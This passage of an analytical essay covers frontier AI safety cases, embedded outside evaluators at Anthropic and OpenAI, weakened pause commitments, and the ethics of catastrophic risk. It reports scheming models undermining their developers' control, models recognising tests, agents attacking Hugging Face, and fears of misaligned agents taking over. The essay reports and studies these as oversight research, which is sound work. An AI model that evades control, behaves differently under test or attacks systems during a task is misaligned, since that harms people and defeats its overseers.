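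Outsiders have published less about the other companies' arguments. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent is six outsiders' review of its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's pilot study of AI agents inside AI companies also covered OpenAI, Google and Meta. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR has also reviewed OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, and METR (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No comparable review of xAI seems to exist.

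### How doubts about premises combine

Words like "likely" make it easy to overlook how quickly doubts accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that if somebody used an AI model for a new kind of attack, people would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. For this claim to hold, three smaller claims must all be true, and the paper gives them illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%.

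If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 43%. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40% + 10% + 20% = 70%, so the chance that all three are true is at least 30%. It can't exceed 60%, the probability of the least likely claim. A company could accurately describe each claim as "likely", but readers might not realise that the conclusion could easily be false.

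The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. The paper calculates that with seven components, an engineer needs to be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion. It expresses doubt that developers could be that confident in claims about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

To turn confidence in an argument into a risk of harm, an engineer also needs the chance of harm if the argument fails:

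P(harm) = P(harm if the argument holds) × P(it holds) + P(harm if it fails) × P(it fails)

Suppose a company is 95% sure of an argument that its model can't cause a catastrophe this year. If the argument is right, the risk is zero, so the total risk is 5% of the risk if the argument is wrong. To keep the total below 1% a year, the risk if the argument is wrong must be below one in five, which experts could reasonably defend for a model of modest abilities. To keep the total below Russell's limit of one in a hundred million, that risk must be below one in five million. The argument can't justify that figure, because the figure applies only if the argument is wrong.

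I think a well-reviewed judgement can stand in for a loose bound but not a strict one.

Companies can strengthen a reasoned judgement by supporting it with separate arguments. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to hold have only a 4% chance of both failing. But arguments about the same model usually share some doubts. If half of each argument's 20% doubt comes from the possibility that the model recognises tests, which would defeat both arguments, the chance that both fail rises to about 11%. A third argument with the same weakness would hardly help.

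*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes getting the probabilities from language models that play a panel of experts, who give estimates and then revise them. Other people could repeat this exercise, which they can't easily do with one engineer's hunch. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong. In the study of ransomware attacks, simulated and human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage sometimes differed more than tenfold.

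The paper finds that credible figures are hard to obtain but still recommends trying, because people must identify a doubt before they can put a number on it. It also recommends that outsiders help look for doubts, since a company's own staff may be looking for reasons to call the system safe. It cites an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

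Some doubts may be impossible to quantify. A developer can't test a model on a type of cyberattack that nobody has invented, so it might promise to watch for new attacks after release. But if that monitoring could be too slow, the developer has to assess the risk from attacks that nobody can describe. In such cases, the paper suggests relying more on resilience, which means arguing that people could withstand an unforeseen attack instead of trying to predict it.

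### Assessors inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find a bad inference but may never learn what the company left out. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and share their evidence and conclusions.

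The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. However, it can't veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). That is a real improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, though with less access and narrower rights to publish.

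METR staff had already been at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Although this figure measures the rate of progress rather than the probability of harm, it shows that assessors can publish an estimate, with its uncertainty, on a question that calls for a lot of judgement.

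The same study shows that a verbal judgement can conceal how close a figure is to a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but "not yet" could have meant 1.2 or 1.97, and only readers of the private report knew how close the figure was to two.

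That closeness matters because companies use thresholds to decide when to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Greater access led to more redactions. Anthropic had cut nothing from the lightweight October review. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that important evidence was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether "about twice" is right, much as they had to trust Anthropic's before.

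OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, has the broadest task described so far. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will examine training, testing and internal use, and whether people could detect such intentions in a model's reasoning. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in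 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. One of the assessors, Goodfire, has a reason to be lenient, since OpenAI had reportedly discussed acquiring it or forming a partnership with it, according to The Information.

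Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside companies to catch problems early enough. It said that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A safety case written just before release would have missed it for the same reason.

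Access doesn't give assessors any power over the company, although Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the company to act as a check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

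The complaint about authority is right, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The complaint about independence is weaker as a prediction of what METR would publish, because a month later METR called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate". METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the study of research speed, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Still, friendly reviewers are most likely to go easy on a company when a bad verdict would do it serious harm, and METR has not yet had to tell Anthropic that its risk is high.

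Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of verifying safety claims is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators' work. Anthropic's redactions show how hard publishing such evidence will be when the best evidence about danger is also useful to competitors.

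### When the models stop being too weak

A qualitative case works best for a model that is far from dangerous. If the model fails most of the tasks a catastrophe would require, experts can disagree by a factor of ten about the details and still agree that the risk is low. Much of METR's agreement with Anthropic was of this kind.

That support weakens as models become more capable, until the company has to rely on its alignment evidence and safeguards, which METR trusted less. The rating might still be "low" after its main support is gone. The ratings are also too imprecise to give a clear warning. Anthropic raised its own from "very low" to "low" in August, but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

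Reviews may also lag behind model progress. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, they would have gained about as much in that time as they used to gain in six months, and a safety margin that used to last a year would last six months.

Numerical estimates would go out of date as quickly as reasoned judgements. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might begin to improve itself rapidly. But an estimate that states its assumptions, such as that a model will score no higher than a set level on a hacking test, at least lets readers see when those assumptions no longer hold.

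Companies could also run the entire assessment on deliberately misaligned models, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, without telling the assessors which models these were. If the assessors reviewed 20 such models and rated none of them "low" risk, then by the 3/n rule the chance of missing a similar model would be below about 15%, with 95% confidence. That is far too high for a strict bound, but it would be a measurement that addresses METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

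## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

If assessors found that a model's risk was high, someone would still have to decide whether it was too high and, if so, stop the work. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each published some form of promise to stop, and each has since weakened it. None of the promises included a probability, so even the strongest left the company to judge how much risk was too much.

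### Anthropic's pledge and its replacement

Anthropic made its promise to pause training in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

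Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy didn't specify those levels.

Anthropic replaced the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate chapter from the company's own plans, which now include public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which Anthropic kept in July in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

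One of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

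The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for much more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

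The last reason is a good reason to rewrite the list of safeguards, but not to drop the pause. A pledge not to train a model without protecting it from theft was meant to prevent training when nobody can provide that protection. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. It could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would never have to stop, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

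The ambiguity is a more serious problem, and it would affect a numerical limit too. A company that can't tell whether its risk is 0.5% or 5% can't tell whether it has exceeded a limit of 1%. But Anthropic had already applied stronger safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and it could have used the same rule to decide whether to pause.

Some people had relied on the old wording. A LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that Anthropic had made it easy to get the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

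### Conditions at the other companies

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would make the world more dangerous regardless of what OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done this. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

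These are real constraints, especially the duty to announce the change, but OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningfully". Suppose a rival's release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%. OpenAI could call another half a percentage point small compared with 5%, although it is half the risk that existed before the release. If five companies reasoned this way and each added half a point, the risk would rise by another two and a half points.

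Google DeepMind weakened its promise in stages. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" put development or deployment on hold, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In 2025 it wrote only that its response "may" include a hold, and its later framework contains no such commitment. Its reasoning was similar to OpenAI's, as it argued in 2025 that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

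Meta's first framework gave "Stop" as the response to a model at the highest risk level. Its 2026 framework gives "Develop with Mitigations" instead. The most likely reason is that Meta now judges a model's risk after adding safeguards, as it did when it released Muse Spark 1.1. Judging risk this way makes sense for misuse, because Meta can put filters between the model and the public, but it makes less sense for loss of control, because a model could cause that kind of harm inside the company while Meta is still developing it.

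xAI had less to withdraw, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered its thresholds non-binding anyway.

A promise to stop also requires someone with the power to carry it out. The Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and its reviewers objected that Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. These powers don't determine how much risk Anthropic may take.

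### Whether one company's pause would help

Anthropic mainly argues that the total risk depends on what its rivals do. If a careful company stops, a careless one may take the lead and put everyone in more danger.

A careful company can sometimes lower the total risk by staying in the race to build superintelligence. Suppose the danger comes entirely from whichever company builds it first, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if that company is careful and 20% if it is careless. If one careful company and one careless company are equally likely to be first, the total risk is 12.5%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 20%, so it should stay in.

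But the careful company's presence also speeds up the race, which may lead both companies to cut corners. If this adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the total with both racing is 22.5%, and the careful company would make the world safer by leaving. The break-even point is an increase of 7.5 percentage points for each company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company has more power to pull its rivals towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, though he doesn't estimate either effect.

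In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

The argument also fails if any company's model could cause a catastrophe, not just the first or most powerful one. If five companies each run an independent 2% risk a year, the total annual risk is about 9.6%. If one stops and the others don't change, it falls to about 7.8%. Recent accidents fit this many-company case better. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that paused would at least stop causing accidents of its own.

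The Future of Life Institute's reviewers answer that conditional promises encourage "a collective race to the bottom". If every company promises to apply its rules strictly only when the others do, each can use the others as an excuse not to. The reviewers want the pause to be mandatory again, whatever other companies do. They are right about the incentives, but they don't show that the world would be safer if the most careful company stopped and the rest continued.

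A short pause may also set a company back less than the companies fear. OpenAI stopped parts of its development in August after the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for its rivals, and still released Astra in September. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the release was received as heralding a "generational leap". This shows that a leading company can pause some of its work alone for a few weeks and remain a leader, though it is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

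A developer with rivals has a reason not to stop alone, but that doesn't justify keeping quiet about the level of risk at which everyone should stop. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry currently match capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic could add that level of risk, stated as a probability, without promising to act on it before its rivals do.

### Slowing down together

The US News' *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for leading developers to jointly slow or pause their work if the risks became too high. OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown within days, and Demis Hassabis had already said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found these offers "heavily conditioned". A pause would begin only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China,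 agreed to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". On 12 September, Amodei published a plan for "pacing the frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed it within nine hours. They endorsed it in social media posts, which don't bind their companies, and Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Berkowitz doesn't mention Meta.

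Amodei wasn't proposing to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet, and thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
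- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and evaluators from METR have since moved into its offices. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, so the plan limits the length of a slowdown but not the level of risk. If that lead were nine months and the necessary safety work took eighteen, under this rule the companies would speed up again with half the work done, however dangerous their models were.

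The plan drew objections from opposite directions. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulations that favoured them. Four days before the plan came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

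At the end of the month, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An audit can show whether a company followed its own rules, but the auditor can enforce a maximum risk only if those rules set one.

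By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while still arguing for a slower pace.

### What the law requires

Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all have developers create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, though California's law does define numerically how much death or damage makes an incident catastrophic.

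The European code comes closest to requiring a limit on risk. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to define its own tiers of risk and explain why the risk it is taking is acceptable. It can define the tiers by what a model can do, so it can follow the code without giving a probability.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so a court could have decided whether a model's risk was acceptable. The final act was closer to California's disclosure rules.

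These rules set no probability limit, so the companies' public arguments were mostly about other things. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute describes the company's policy work as generally positive. The Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month. They called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy" and found xAI largely silent, apart from Musk's personal support for SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole European code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

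None of these positions shows how a company would respond to a numerical limit. OpenAI's attitude to compulsory audits is the closest evidence, since an auditor would probably have to check any such limit. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states, including Massachusetts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company was working on safeguards governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

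The effect of a numerical limit would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. If developers had to show that their yearly chance of losing control was below Russell's one in a hundred million, the limit would amount to a moratorium on releasing frontier models, because no developer can show that today. If a regulator had to prove that the risk was higher, the limit would rarely stop a release. The burden of proof would matter less with a looser limit, such as one in a hundred, because a well-reviewed argument might be enough to show that a weak model meets it.

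Amodei's November essay proposes American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A speed limit could be numerical, but it would restrict how fast models improve rather than how much danger they pose. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to hold companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. Under liability, a judge decides after the harm has happened what was acceptable. This would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, and both men think liability isn't enough alone.

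International agreements have been vaguer. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, governments and companies promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The declaration sets no common risk limits or deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A common framework could make a shared limit possible later, because countries can't enforce the same limit until they measure risk in the same way.

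### Taking a risk on everyone's behalf

The ethical objection is that a company has no right to choose this risk for other people, even if it chooses carefully. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, makes this case in his August 2025 essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with you and two of your family in the back. You would refuse a jump that saves five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

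Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but a catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of four, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the odds. Unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he might endanger. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the essay's date. No catastrophe followed, but that was the most likely outcome even if the risk was 1%.

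Häggström wouldn't object to a model with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a world war. The difficulty is deciding how much more risk than that is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

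The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, because humanity faces other threats that AI might help it survive. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Russell's limit would amount to 80 a year if every loss of control killed everyone. When two thoughtful computer scientists disagree this much about what risk is acceptable, it is hard to justify letting one company's executives decide.

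If every new model carried an independent 2% risk of causing human extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Limiting the risk from each model therefore isn't enough. Somebody also has to decide how much risk all the companies may take together, and how to divide it among them.

Häggström doesn't think every person should have a veto, because almost any large project affects someone who objects. He argues instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This standard is more reasonable but still hard to meet, because American voters could consent for only about 4% of the people at risk. Not building AI would also harm people who never agreed to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within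 5 to 10 years. That is a strong reason to take some risk, and also a reason to ask the people who would share the risk and the cures whether to take it.

Häggström also responds to the argument that if a careful company doesn't build it, someone else will. He accepts that this helps explain the companies' behaviour, but not that it excuses them. He compares a company that always acts on this logic to a player who always betrays the others in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone does worse if all betray than if all cooperate. He thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do, so he wants strict American regulation followed shortly by binding international agreements.

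His answer works best if the other side believes the danger is real. Chinese leaders who put the risk at one in a million would have little reason to stop, and if America paused alone, it would lose its lead without removing much of the danger. But a company that gives this reply is predicting how its rivals will act, and it should be willing to test that prediction by offering terms. The United States and China have at least begun talking, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

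In the same essay, Amodei gives one condition under which Anthropic would stop, regardless of what its rivals did. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say how likely failure would have to be for Anthropic to change its mind.
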